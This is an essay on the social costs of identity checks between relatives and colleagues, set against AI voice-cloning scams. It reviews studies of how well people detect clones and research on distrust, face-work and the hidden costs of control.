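# The social cost of identity checks between people who trust each other

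## Verification, trust and what voice cloning changed

An identity check is any step that makes a person show that they are who or what they say they are. Such checks are common between strangers, as when a border guard inspects a passport or a website requires a password. Checks between people who already trust each other have further drawbacks, because the honest person loses time, sometimes fails the check, and may feel doubted. Researchers have seldom measured these effects directly, and most of what they know about them comes from related work on control, employee monitoring and passwords.

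Checking a loved one's identity became a practical matter for ordinary families once software could copy a voice. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother, told a Senate subcommittee that criminals had called her, claimed to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter and demanded a ransom. DeStefano heard what sounded like her daughter and believed it was her. The voice was an AI copy, and the plot collapsed when DeStefano learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her testimony, in which she asked how often anyone had stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity and answered "more than likely, never".

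DFN's online-safety guide *AI Voice Cloning* describes a more ordinary version. A parent gets a call in their son's voice, saying he has had an accident or is in jail, needs money now, and begging them to tell nobody. A second caller, supposedly a lawyer or a police officer, comes on the line to hurry the parent. The parent can ask for proof or pay. Asking does no harm if the caller is a thief, but if it really is the son, hurt and frightened, his parent's first response is to test him.

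### Terms

*Verification* is any check of who a person is or what they are (a nurse, a tenant, an employee on sick leave). *Authentication* is verification of identity by something a person knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a face. *Trust* means relying on someone without checking, in the expectation that they will not take advantage. By that definition, nobody can fully trust and check at the same moment, but it matters what the checker has stopped relying on. A father who hangs up and redials his son's number has stopped relying on the phone line, but may rely on his son as much as ever.

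*Friction* is the time, effort and interruption that a check imposes on the person being checked. A check can also give the wrong answer. In a *false rejection*, an honest person fails, and in a *false acceptance*, an impostor passes. A stricter check usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. For example, a parent who demands perfect answers to family trivia will stop more impostors but also hang up on their own children more often. The *base rate* is the share of all contacts that are fraudulent. When it is low, as it presumably is for calls that appear to come from one's own children, nearly everyone checked is honest.

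### The check that nobody noticed

People have always authenticated each other on the phone, usually without noticing. When a daughter says hello, her father recognises her voice. He has authenticated her by something she is, without friction or any cause for resentment. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) explains that people remember familiar voices precisely enough to recognise the speaker reliably. Hearing a familiar voice also brings to mind what the listener knows about that person, even when the listener does not consciously put a name to the voice. A familiar face works in much the same way on a video call or at the front door.

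The arrangement depended on the daughter being the only person who could produce her voice. Mimics existed, but a thief could hardly hire one to imitate a stranger's child. Cloning software now needs a few seconds of audio, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), and a voicemail greeting or a video on social media contains that much. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that a convincing likeness does not prove that the person spoke.

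The father still recognises her voice as quickly and involuntarily as before, and with the same feelings, but he can no longer be sure from the voice alone that it is her. To be sure, he has to do something she will notice. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies audio deepfakes, told Scientific American that there is currently no obvious way other than an agreed code word to know that a caller is who they claim to be. Hanging up and ringing back, which DFN recommends, is another way, but she will notice that too.

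### How well people spot a fake

How much voice cloning has weakened voice recognition as an identity check depends on whether listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one. The evidence on this is fairly consistent for strangers' voices and thin for the voices of loved ones.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. One group heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, compared with a typical 11% when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. The other group heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of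 the clones and only 67% of the genuine recordings.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that 50 British listeners labelled clones human 58% of the time and real recordings 62%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve listening studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that a large share of them put accuracy between 60% and 80%. Sun and colleagues conclude that short training helps a little but does not close the gap.

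Most of these tests use neutral sentences rather than what a scammer would say. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used four scripted openings for scam calls, each read by two men and two synthetic voices, and played the 16 clips to 22 people. The listeners got 37.5% right, which looks worse than guessing partly because every "unsure" counted as an error. They took "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a human, although the scripts put the same stumbles into both versions. They also took smooth, crisp or flat speech as signs of AI, and for five of the eight human recordings the most common answer was "AI". Because the synthetic voices were generic, the experiment tested whether people can recognize a machine, not whether they can detect an impersonation.

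This evidence doesn't cover a mother hearing a clone of her child's voice. DeStefano had listened to her daughter for 15 years, while Barrington's listeners had never met the speakers. Familiarity could make people better or worse at detecting a clone. Kuch and colleagues cite research showing that people who know a voice can notice small deviations in its melody, timing and accent. In their own online study, followers of two content creators rated an animated character that spoke with a clone of the voice of the creator they knew better. Participants often recognised the voice and remarked on where it fell short. But Gohsen and colleagues describe a study whose participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and identified it correctly in only 37% of cases. A professor's voice is still much less familiar than a child's, and nobody in these experiments believed that a relative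 was in danger. Gohsen and colleagues did find, with 30 listeners, that a light memory task does not generally make people worse at detecting clones, but panic may have a different effect.

There is better evidence on familiarity for faces, and it is discouraging. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed 24 people 104 silent clips each, about 13 seconds long, which included genuine footage, face swaps and human look-alikes. After each clip they asked whether the person was, say, Barack Obama. They never asked whether the clip was real or fake, so the task was closer to ordinary recognition than most detection tests are. The viewers were right 81% of the time overall, and 95% of the time in the part with human look-alikes, yet they accepted over a quarter of the fakes. They accepted more fakes of famous people (31.9%) than of actors they knew only from a short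 introductory video (20.4%), though they also rejected fewer genuine clips of the famous people (9.6%, compared with 28.2% for the actors).

Knowing a face seems to have made viewers more likely to accept anything that showed it as real, whether it was genuine or fake. Part of the difference may come from the fakes themselves, because generators may have trained on more footage of celebrities, a possibility that Arisoy and colleagues raise and can only partly exclude. Many of the face swaps also came from Celeb-DF, a dataset published in 2020, and newer tools make better ones.

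The opposite error, doubting a genuine voice, matters just as much for the social cost of checks, and it may be growing. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% caught in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. The comparison is limited because the players were anonymous volunteers, all the audio was in English, and the two rounds used different sets of recordings. Half the clips were also fake, a larger share than people would expect among calls from home.

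Still, Lavan and colleagues saw something similar under tighter control. They played the same 40 human recordings to different listeners in two experiments. Listeners who heard them among generic synthetic voices, which are easier to spot, called the human recordings human 81% of the time. For those who heard them among good clones, the figure was 62%.

Side by side, the error rates look like this:

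| Study | Who judged what | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 listeners, strangers' voices | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 listeners, strangers' voices | 58% | 38% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 players, mixed voices | 29% | 36% |
| Arisoy and colleagues | 24 viewers, silent videos | 27% | 12% |

The last row comes from a different question ("is this X?"), so it does not show that faces are safer than voices. The results in every row would be poor for an identity check, since a bank would soon change a procedure that turned away a third of its real customers and let in a third of the thieves.

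### What the FBI counted, and what it could not

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the best-known measure of scale. In 2025 the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 22,364 complaints that it labelled AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble, account for just over $5 million, or less than 1%.

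So the call that frightens families most accounts for a very small part of recorded losses. That figure could be too high or too low. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, so a victim's suspicion is enough. But a parent who never realised that the voice was a copy has no reason to mention AI, and the FBI notes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. AARP, the American association for older people, also notes that fraud often goes unreported. A plot that fails, as the one against DeStefano did, adds nothing to the losses, however much it frightened her.

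The FBI counts complaints and leaves out honest calls, so its figures can't show what share of calls are fraudulent. No agency seems to count how often real sons and daughters have had to prove who they are.

### Channel, identity, character

A parent who asks for proof may be expressing any of three doubts, and they are easy to confuse in the moment.

A check can address three kinds of doubt. The first is about the channel. A thief may have taken over a phone number or an email account, or may be faking a video feed. The natural remedy is a call-back, which means ending the contact and reaching the person again on a number already known. The second is about identity, which a code word or a passport can help establish. The third is about honesty, when the checker knows who is talking but wonders whether the story is true.

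The wording of a request often does not show which kind of doubt prompted it. "Send me a photo of where you are" is a question about identity when a stranger claims to be holding one's son, but a question about character when a parent sends it on a Saturday night to a sixteen-year-old who said he would be at the library. Voice cloning gives people new reasons to doubt channels and identities but not character, since a daughter does not become less truthful because a stranger can copy her voice. She still has to guess why she is being asked for proof.

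How doubts about identity mix with doubts about character depends on the setting. Families used to rely almost entirely on recognising each other, so an explicit check is new and has no etiquette yet. Colleagues recognise each other too, but their employer has the authority to impose checks and already runs some that concern character, on expenses or working hours, and a new identity check is added to those. Müller and Choong mention a $25 million theft by deepfake video call. The FBI puts AI-related losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or another official to obtain a payment, at $30 million for 2025.

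Customer service agents often couldn't recognize a caller's voice even before voice cloning. Except at branches where staff knew the regulars, the person answering the phone had never met the customer and had to rely on questions or passwords from the start. Customers can't be sure who they are talking to either. The FBI has warned that criminals pose as a bank's support staff to take over accounts, and it counted about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers. A customer who gets a call from the bank therefore has as much reason to ask for proof of identity as the bank does, but usually has less power to insist on it.

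## Why a request for proof can insult

A daughter can know that thieves copy voices and still feel hurt when her father asks her to prove who she is. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel offered an explanation for this kind of hurt in the 1960s. He argued that people rely in their daily dealings on assumptions they never state and could hardly list if asked.

One assumption that Garfinkel took from the philosopher Alfred Schutz is that things are what they appear to be. *Social Beings and Social Actions* (Jarske, 2016) explains that people also assume things appear the same way to everyone else, until something shows otherwise. When a woman says she has a flat tyre, people assume that she has one, and they assume that the man who comes in at six and kisses their mother is their father. People don't normally weigh the evidence for such things, and anyone who wants to needs a reason.

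Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities*, described what should happen when somebody doubts without a reason. The person doubted will demand an explanation and become angry if there is none. The doubter should feel embarrassed, because he has to act as if he did not know what every competent adult knows. Asking for proof of identity likewise suspends the assumption that people are who they appear to be. When a father asks his daughter "how do I know it's you?", she will look for the reason. If she has not heard about cloned voices, or does not think of them at that moment, the most likely reasons she can find will be about her or him.

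Garfinkel called this mutual reliance on shared assumptions "trust", a broader use of the word than relying on someone not to take advantage. Two chess players who dislike each other still trust each other in this sense, because each assumes that the other is playing chess. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, describes it as a background condition for actions that people can understand. Turowetz and Rawls (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, stress that it requires a minimum of equality and reciprocity. This requirement may partly explain why it grates when a bank rings a customer and asks for her date of birth but offers no proof of its own identity.

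### Lodgers in their own homes

Garfinkel looked for hidden assumptions by having his students break them. In the best-known exercise, he asked 49 students to act like lodgers in their own homes for between fifteen minutes and an hour. They were to be polite, avoid anything personal, use formal address and speak only when spoken to. They could not tell their families why.

Nine of them did not succeed. Five refused, four because they were afraid and one because she did not want to upset her mother, who had a weak heart. The other four tried and failed. Two families thought the performance was a joke and would not change their minds, one suspected there was something behind it but did not care what, and one pair of parents decided that their daughter was being unusually nice because she wanted something.

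In the other forty homes the relatives were bewildered, and many were shocked, embarrassed or angry. They accused the students of being selfish, inconsiderate and rude, and asked whether they were ill or had lost a job. One student infuriated his mother by asking, in front of her friends, whether she minded if he took a snack from the refrigerator, though he had been helping himself for years. Relatives looked for explanations, such as too much study or a quarrel with a fiancée, and when they found none, some withdrew or threatened to treat the student the same way. Telling the families the truth always repaired the situation, but few found it funny. *Researching the Real World* (Harvey, 2012) quotes a sister who replied on her family's behalf: "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know."

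The refrigerator example shows how courtesy can offend. By asking his mother's permission, as a considerate guest would, the son treated his place in the house as unsettled. A father's request for a code word may hurt his daughter in a similar way, however politely he asks.

In another exercise, which came closer to open suspicion, Garfinkel told students to start a conversation and act on the belief that the other person had hidden motives for whatever they said and was trying to trick them. Only two of the 35 students tried this on strangers. The others feared losing control of the situation and picked friends, roommates or relatives, often rehearsing at length beforehand.

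Students found it hard to stay suspicious. They forgot the assignment while they listened, and one said that distrust took so much effort that she could not follow the conversation. For many, supposing that the other person was not what he seemed meant supposing that he was angry with them and hated them. Their partners complained that they had done nothing to deserve such treatment, but usually tried to explain themselves and make peace, and showed open anger only when that failed.

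A student who tried Garfinkel's exercise on a stranger repeatedly asked a bus driver whether the bus would really go down the street she wanted. He assured her several times, then shouted, in front of all the passengers, asking how often he had to tell her. She fled to the back of the bus with cold feet and a burning face, which fits Garfinkel's prediction about embarrassment. The prediction mostly failed at home, where few students who tested friends or relatives felt ashamed. One wrote that after playing someone whom others hated, he really did feel hated and left the table very angry.

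In the case most relevant to checks in families, a married student hinted at dinner that her husband might not have been playing poker on an evening when he said he was. He stayed calm, then grew gentle and attentive. When she confessed that it was an exercise, he walked off and was gloomy and wary all evening. The next day he told her that he had been greatly relieved to learn the truth, but that the episode had shaken his idea of what kind of person she was. Although he had been cleared completely, he went on wondering about her suspicious nature.

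Garfinkel said that these were demonstrations meant to aid the imagination, not strictly experiments. Harvey notes that work of this kind does not attempt controls or causal explanation. The students chose their own targets and wrote up the scenes themselves. No comparison group behaved oddly without implying doubt, and some of the anger was probably a reaction to the strangeness alone. A third exercise supports that reading. When 23 students pressed friends to clarify ordinary remarks, such as a mention of a flat tyre, the friends became hostile within minutes although nobody had questioned their honesty. No student asked a relative to prove who he was. The reports do show how quickly people look for a reason when someone close to them stops taking the usual things for granted, and how much the reason matters once they have it.

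### Face

Garfinkel's students embarrassed people as well as angering them, and the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1955 essay *On Face-Work* offers an explanation. Goffman used "face" for the positive image of themselves that people claim through the way they act in an encounter. Face depends on others going along with the claim, so people in conversation normally protect each other's face as well as their own.

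When a daughter rings and says "hi, it's me", she claims to be someone who does not need to give her name. Asking her for proof means rejecting that claim, at least for the moment, and the rejection is greater when the claimed relationship is closer. A traveller makes no such claim to a border guard, which helps explain why most people hand over a passport at a border without offence but would be astonished if their brother asked for one.

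The father's face is at risk too, since he presents himself as a parent who knows his own child. By asking, he either admits that he cannot tell her from a thief or shows himself to be a suspicious person, as the poker player concluded about his wife. People often avoid a threat to face by not raising the matter, so a father who doubts a call may not ask for proof.

Goffman also described how people repair the damage. Someone points out the offence, the offender makes an offering (an apology or a new interpretation of what he did), the other person accepts it, and the offender shows gratitude. "Sorry, somebody rang Grandma last week pretending to be you" is such an offering, because it presents the check as a precaution against the thief rather than a sign of distrust in the daughter. Garfinkel's families accepted explanations in much the same way, though in some homes both the family and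 the student kept wondering how much of the performance the student had meant.

### Five dollars and a stranger

If open doubt is insulting, people should sometimes pay to avoid showing it, even to someone they will never meet. In 2014, David Dunning, a psychologist then at Cornell University, and colleagues published six experiments that tested this with 645 students in the United States and Germany.

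Medical News Today describes an experiment in which a student received $5 and could keep it or give it to an anonymous stranger. If the student gave it away, the sum grew to $20, and the stranger could keep everything or send $10 back. The researchers randomly assigned other students to a version in which the stranger had to flip a coin to decide whether the $10 went back.

Students could keep $5 or give it up for a chance of getting $10 back. When a coin decided the outcome, that chance was worth $5 on average. When a stranger decided, the students expected to get the money back only 37% of the time, which made the chance worth $3.70. Yet 67% gave up the $5 when the stranger decided, compared with 44% when the coin did. In another experiment, where students chose among all three options, 54% trusted the stranger, 24% kept the money and 22% chose the coin. Across four of the experiments,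 62% trusted the stranger, although their stated expectations and tolerance for risk implied that only 20% would.

Generosity alone does not explain the gap, since the stranger gains from the gift in both versions. Dunning and colleagues concluded that people trust because they feel they ought to respect the other person's character, and that anxiety or guilt about not doing so drives much of the behaviour. Keeping the $5 when the stranger has a free choice implies that he would probably cheat, while keeping it when a coin decides implies nothing about him.

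In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that trusting is a general social norm. They argue that if it were, anyone could exploit the people who reliably obeyed it, and third parties would punish those who withheld trust. An earlier study they cite found no such punishment. They accept the weaker claim that people regard those who trust as more moral, and they leave open whether a feeling of obligation makes people trust too much once other motives are accounted for.

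Krueger and colleagues are right that outsiders rarely punish a refusal to trust, but Dunning's explanation doesn't need outsiders. People can feel guilty in private, and any guilt in these experiments had to be private because the players were anonymous. Most of the rules of thumb that Krueger and colleagues propose don't explain the gap well. For example, people may guess what a stranger will do by asking what they would do themselves. That would lead them to trust by making them more hopeful, but these students were not hopeful.

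Among people who know each other, the person who feels distrusted can also do the punishing, without a third party. The relatives in Garfinkel's reports sulked, shouted and retaliated. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a quieter form of retaliation in the laboratory, where many people gave less once someone set them a minimum. So the norm against open distrust may be strong within families even if it is weak in society at large.

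The experiment applies only partly to identity checks. Dunning's students risked $5 and could not check anything, while a father on the phone can also ask for proof, which is less damning than hanging up. The experiment does show that many people will take a bet they expect to lose rather than act on a low opinion of someone, even when that person will never know who made the choice.

### When distrust wrongs a person

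A person can feel insulted without being wronged. The bus driver had reason to be annoyed, but the student did him no great injustice. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes distrust unfair to the person distrusted, and their answers depend on what exactly the distrustful person doubts.

In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier distinguished trust, which means relying on someone's goodwill, from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours, according to legend, set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill. Open distrust is personal because it calls the other person's goodwill into question.

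Baier also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is morally sound, which is roughly whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. The same test applies to checks. A father can tell his daughter exactly why he wants a code word without damaging her trust. An employer who introduces a location check "for security" but really wants to know who leaves early cannot admit this without damaging the staff's trust, and the staff have a grievance even if they never find out.

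Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) defines distrusting people about something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and not relying on them to keep that commitment. This seems to clear the father who asks his daughter for proof on the phone, because he does not think that she breaks her commitments and only wonders whether she is the caller. But the caller said "it's me", and anyone who says something takes on a commitment to its being true. If the caller was his daughter, he did not rely on a commitment she had made.

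The father can answer that he doubted an unknown caller, who turned out to be her, and that he would have believed her at once if he had known who was calling. This seems a good answer to the charge that he wronged her, but it may not comfort her much at the time, particularly if she was calling from a hospital.

In *Humble Trust* (2019), Jason D'Cruz argues that people notice the danger of trusting a cheat but overlook the danger of distrusting someone honest, who may be shut out for having done nothing wrong. Distrust also tends to keep itself going. Krueger and colleagues observe this in suspicious people, whose low expectations "can never be falsified" because they avoid the dealings that would correct them. D'Cruz recommends being sceptical about one's own feelings of trust and distrust, staying curious about who might prove reliable, and taking care not to distrust people who deserve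 better.

The risk of insult may be a reason to check voices routinely. Müller and Choong found that listeners often mistake genuine recordings for fakes, so a father who asks for proof whenever his daughter "sounds a bit off" will be relying on a feeling that is often wrong. He does better to ask on every call that involves money, whoever is calling and however they sound. A bank that questions only the callers whose accents its staff find suspicious commits the wrong that D'Cruz describes, even if each agent is polite. Unlike avoiding someone, checking also gives the checker a chance to learn that he was mistaken.

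A check arguably need not wrong anyone if it protects both sides. A daughter who phones her parents for help, for example, has her own reasons for wanting one. A thief who copies her voice can take her parents' money in her name, and once the family has heard about such thefts, they may not believe her when she calls in real trouble. A code word lets her show that the call is real. The argument is strongest if she agreed to the code beforehand, can remember it under stress and is allowed to ask her father for it too. It is much weaker for a bank customer of twenty years who never chose the security questions and gets locked out for forgetting an answer. Even when a check wrongs nobody, the person asked can still feel hurt.

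### How impostors use the reluctance to ask

A thief who pretends to be a relative makes it harder for the target to ask for proof. The target can ask an unknown caller "who is this?" without giving offense, but the same question may insult a son, and it seems cruel when he sounds distressed. The reluctance that DeStefano described to the senators is a form of decency that most people would want in a parent.

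The call that DFN describes, with a son in jail and then a lawyer on the line, makes checking harder in two more ways. The lawyer or police officer has authority, so the target would have to doubt an official as well as a child. The plea to tell nobody also rules out the easiest remedy, which is to ask a friend. Krueger and colleagues recommend asking other people whether they would trust the person in question, since a friend has no relationship to protect and can doubt freely.

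The psychologists illustrate the problem with a man in Tampa, whom they call Max, and a woman in Tasmania, whom they call Maggie. The two had texted for weeks and exchanged photographs but had never spoken by video. She had sent him $300 to renew his passport and promised to pay his air fare, and to his friends' astonishment he was preparing to go. The psychologists heard the story second-hand and do not know whether either party was a fraud. Both had obvious reasons to ask for proof, but asking would have become more awkward with each week of friendly messages.

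Targets also explain away some of the signs that could expose a thief. Garfinkel's families first put strange behaviour down to ordinary causes, such as overwork or illness, and became angry only when those explanations failed. A parent who notices that a voice is slightly wrong can just as easily blame crying or a bad line. Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), described how audiences tactfully overlook small slips in a performance. This habit spares honest people a great deal of embarrassment, but it also helps impostors.

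Staying suspicious during a conversation is also tiring, as the student found when she could not follow what her friend was saying. A parent trying to follow a caller's urgent story may have the same difficulty. This is an inference, and the memory-task experiment by Gohsen and colleagues is some evidence against it. But their listeners had been told to judge the voices, while a parent on the phone must first think to doubt the caller.

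If the parent does ask for proof, an impostor can act hurt. Honest people also take offence at being doubted, so the parent learns very little from an indignant "Mum, how can you ask me that?" and is likely to apologise, even to an impostor.

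## What experiments show about control and distrust

Garfinkel's students showed that open doubt can offend, but their reports can't be used to measure how much goodwill is lost. Economists have tried to measure this loss with a game in which one player can force another to meet a minimum standard of behaviour. They look at how this affects generosity beyond the minimum. The goodwill or effort lost because people react badly to control is its *hidden cost*, and economists call people who give less under control *control-averse*.

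Nobody in these games had to prove who they were, but the games are still relevant to identity checks. A minimum and an identity check both guard against bad behaviour, and an honest person can take either one as a sign that somebody thought them capable of it.

### The ten-point minimum

The best-known version of the game comes from *Distrust*, a working paper by Falk and Kosfeld (2004), published in revised form as *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in Zurich anonymously, and each pair played once. One student, the "agent", started with 120 points, and the other, the "principal", started with none. (In economics, an agent acts for a principal, as an employee does for an employer.) The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received twice that number. If the agent gave up 40, both students ended with 80.

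The principal's only decision was whether to let the agent give anything from 0 to 120 or require him to give at least 10. The instructions did not mention trust or distrust. Each agent had to say what he would give in each case before he learned which option his principal had chosen, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same agent's choices with and without the minimum.

An agent who cared only about money would give nothing if left free and 10 if the principal set a minimum of 10, so she would gain by setting it. A fair-minded agent who thinks 40 is the decent amount can give 40 with or without the minimum, so she has no reason not to set it. On both assumptions, a sensible principal always sets the minimum.

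The 72 agents gave 23.0 points on average when they were free to choose and 17.5 when the principal imposed a minimum. Since the principal receives double what the agent gives, imposing the minimum reduced her earnings by about 11 points. About 57% of agents gave less under the minimum than when free, and their average gift fell from 32.3 to 18.7. Another 18% behaved as pure self-interest predicts, and 21% gave something when free and at least as much under the minimum.

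Most principals seem to have anticipated this. Although insisting guaranteed them 20 points, 71% left the agent free. Those who insisted expected smaller gifts (19.4 on average, against 25.7 among the others) and were more confident in their guesses. Both groups received roughly what they expected. Falk and Kosfeld, borrowing from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy of distrust.

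David Packard, a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, told a story about working for General Electric (GE) in the late 1930s. GE zealously guarded its tool and parts bins against theft by the staff, and many employees responded by taking tools whenever they could. At his own company, Packard kept the storerooms open.

### The same minimum with nobody behind it

People may give less under a minimum for reasons other than distrust. They may have taken the number 10 as a hint about the right amount. A gift may also feel less generous when part of it is compulsory.

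Falk and Kosfeld tested this with another 72 students, in a version of the game where the principal made no decision and the rules required every agent to give at least 10. These agents had the same options and payoffs as agents whose principal had imposed the minimum, but no principal had chosen it, so they couldn't take it as a sign of what anyone thought of them. They gave 28.7 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum, and 25% of them gave only 10, compared with 53%.

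If the hint or the compulsion had caused the low gifts, gifts would have been low here too. That leaves the principal's choice, and what the agent took it to mean, as the explanation. Two of the 36 agents in this group gave unusually large sums, 70 and 119 points, and without them the average would be about 25. The difference does not depend on them, though, because the medians, which outliers barely affect, are 20 and 10.

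After the main game, 86% of the agents agreed that the minimum signalled distrust, though Falk and Kosfeld warn that they may have prompted this answer by using the word "distrust". If the answers are taken at face value, roughly three-quarters of the agents who had not reduced their gift still saw distrust in the minimum. People can notice that someone doubts them and cooperate as fully as before, so smooth compliance with a check is poor evidence that nobody minded it. When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents in the published study how control felt, most of those who reacted negatively mentioned the restriction on their choice as well as distrust.

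### Smaller costs in most replications

The finding that control leaves the principal worse off has not held up well. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reports a repeat of the game with the minimum of 10. It again found hidden costs, but they did not exceed what the principal gained from the minimum, and most principals insisted on it. A larger study, *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011), reports four runs of the game with 476 students in all, using minimums of 5 and 10. It largely confirmed that hidden costs exist but found that they are usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

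Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, an earlier version with three of the repetitions, give the detail for students in Jena in Germany and Trento in Italy. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, ran the same game in Amherst, Massachusetts. With a minimum of 10, the results were:

| Study and place | Agents | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum | Agents who gave less under the minimum |
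|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld, Zurich | 72 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 57% |
| Ploner and colleagues, Jena, mixed subjects | 29 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Ploner and colleagues, Trento | 30 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 23% |
| Ploner and colleagues, Jena, mostly economics and business students | 33 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 45% |
| Burdin and colleagues, Amherst | 38 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 42% |
| Ploner and colleagues, Jena, no money at stake | 57 | 27.8 | 20.6 | 46% |

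In every place, at least a sizeable minority gave less under the minimum. But in the first Jena group and in Trento, about six in ten agents gave more, because they would otherwise have given less than 10. Few agents in Zurich would have given less than 10, so the minimum gained the principal little there. Whether control benefits the principal therefore depends on how many people would behave badly without it as well as on how many resent it.

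Ploner and colleagues report that in the published Zurich study, a minimum gift of 5 cut the average from 25.1 to 12.2, while a minimum of 20 made no significant difference. A weak control seems to offend people about as much as a moderate one and guarantees less. If identity checks work the same way, the worst kind would be a question that any thief could answer from a social media profile, because the customer would still feel doubted and the bank would gain almost no security.

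The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Ploner and colleagues paid 228 students a flat 10 euros, whatever they chose in the game. With no money depending on their choices, the hidden costs of control did outweigh its benefit. The main reason is that agents said they would give 27.8 points when they were not controlled, about twice the 13.8 that similar students in Jena gave up when the points were worth money, so they had more to withdraw when they were.

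Ploner and colleagues also gave their students Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which describes five imaginary workplaces where a boss either trusts or controls the staff. Students reported lower motivation under control in all five, and even those in Trento, where the minimum had raised gifts in the game, did so in four. Control apparently puts people off less when they have to pay for their reactions than they say it would. People surveyed about how they would feel if their mother demanded a code word are likely to overstate the damage in the same way.

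Such answers still deserve some weight. Goodwill in the game costs the agent money, which gives him a reason to withhold it anyway, whereas a relative gives up almost nothing by being warm or sulking on the telephone. In that respect, a quarrel over a code word may be closer to the version without money, though none of these experiments involved relatives.

### Punishment for control or reward for trust

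Burdin and colleagues also ran a version that raises doubts about what the original game measures. A neutral third player, who received a fixed $5, decided whether to impose the minimum. Only two of the 53 agents gave less under control in this version, compared with 42% when the principal decided.

Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents reward a principal for trusting them and do not punish one for controlling them, although their results at first appear to confirm Falk and Kosfeld. Under the minimum, agents gave about the same whoever had imposed it, averaging 17.5 points with the principal and 18.0 with the third party. When left free, they gave 21.2 points if the principal had made that choice and 12.9 if the third party had.

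The Zurich students gave much more under a minimum set by the rules than under one set by the principal, which suggests that they were punishing the principal. This is hard to reconcile with the Amherst result. The Zurich agents in the rules version did not know that anyone could have left them free, while the Amherst agents knew that somebody had considered this and decided against it, so perhaps a restriction feels different once people know that it was avoidable. The two groups of students may also have differed. In both experiments, the reaction depended on whether the person who stood to gain made the decision.

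The disagreement matters for identity checks. If people punish control, each request for proof reduces goodwill somewhat. If they instead reward its absence, a father who asks his daughter for the code word gets ordinary treatment and loses only the gratitude he would have received for taking her word. That gratitude presumably disappears if the check is compulsory. The relatives in Garfinkel's reports did show active resentment, though they faced behaviour much odder than a ten-point minimum.

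### Two conditions that make control acceptable

Employers who monitor their staff usually explain why. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) quotes the 2001 code of conduct of the American telephone company Verizon, which presents monitoring as a general policy that protects employees and company assets. Schnedler and Vadovic guessed that people would be more willing to see control as legitimate if it does not single them out, or if it protects something that already belongs to the person in control.

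In their model of guilt, the agent feels guilty whenever the principal ends up with less than he thinks she expected. Each point he holds back leaves him with one more point and her with two fewer, and he feels θ (theta) units of guilt for each point she falls short. Holding back a point therefore gains him 1 and adds 2θ of guilt, so if θ is greater than one half, he does best to give exactly what he thinks she expects.

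In this model, a minimum lowers the gift because it changes what the agent thinks the principal expects. Suppose he believes she expects 25 points from an agent she leaves free, but only 12 from one she feels she must control. He then gives 25 when free and 12 under the minimum, and feels no guilt either way. If he can see some other reason for the minimum, he has no grounds to lower his estimate and gives 25 in both cases. Schnedler and Vadovic call control legitimate when it does not lower the agent's estimate, so in the model legitimate control has no hidden cost by definition. It was still an open question whether their two conditions would keep real people from lowering their estimates.

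Researchers at the University of Mannheim tested this with three versions of the game and about 33 pairs of students in each. The first version repeated the Zurich game, and about 37% of agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Principals lost an average of about 7 points from these reactions and gained about 8 from agents who would otherwise have given less than 10, so control made no clear difference overall.

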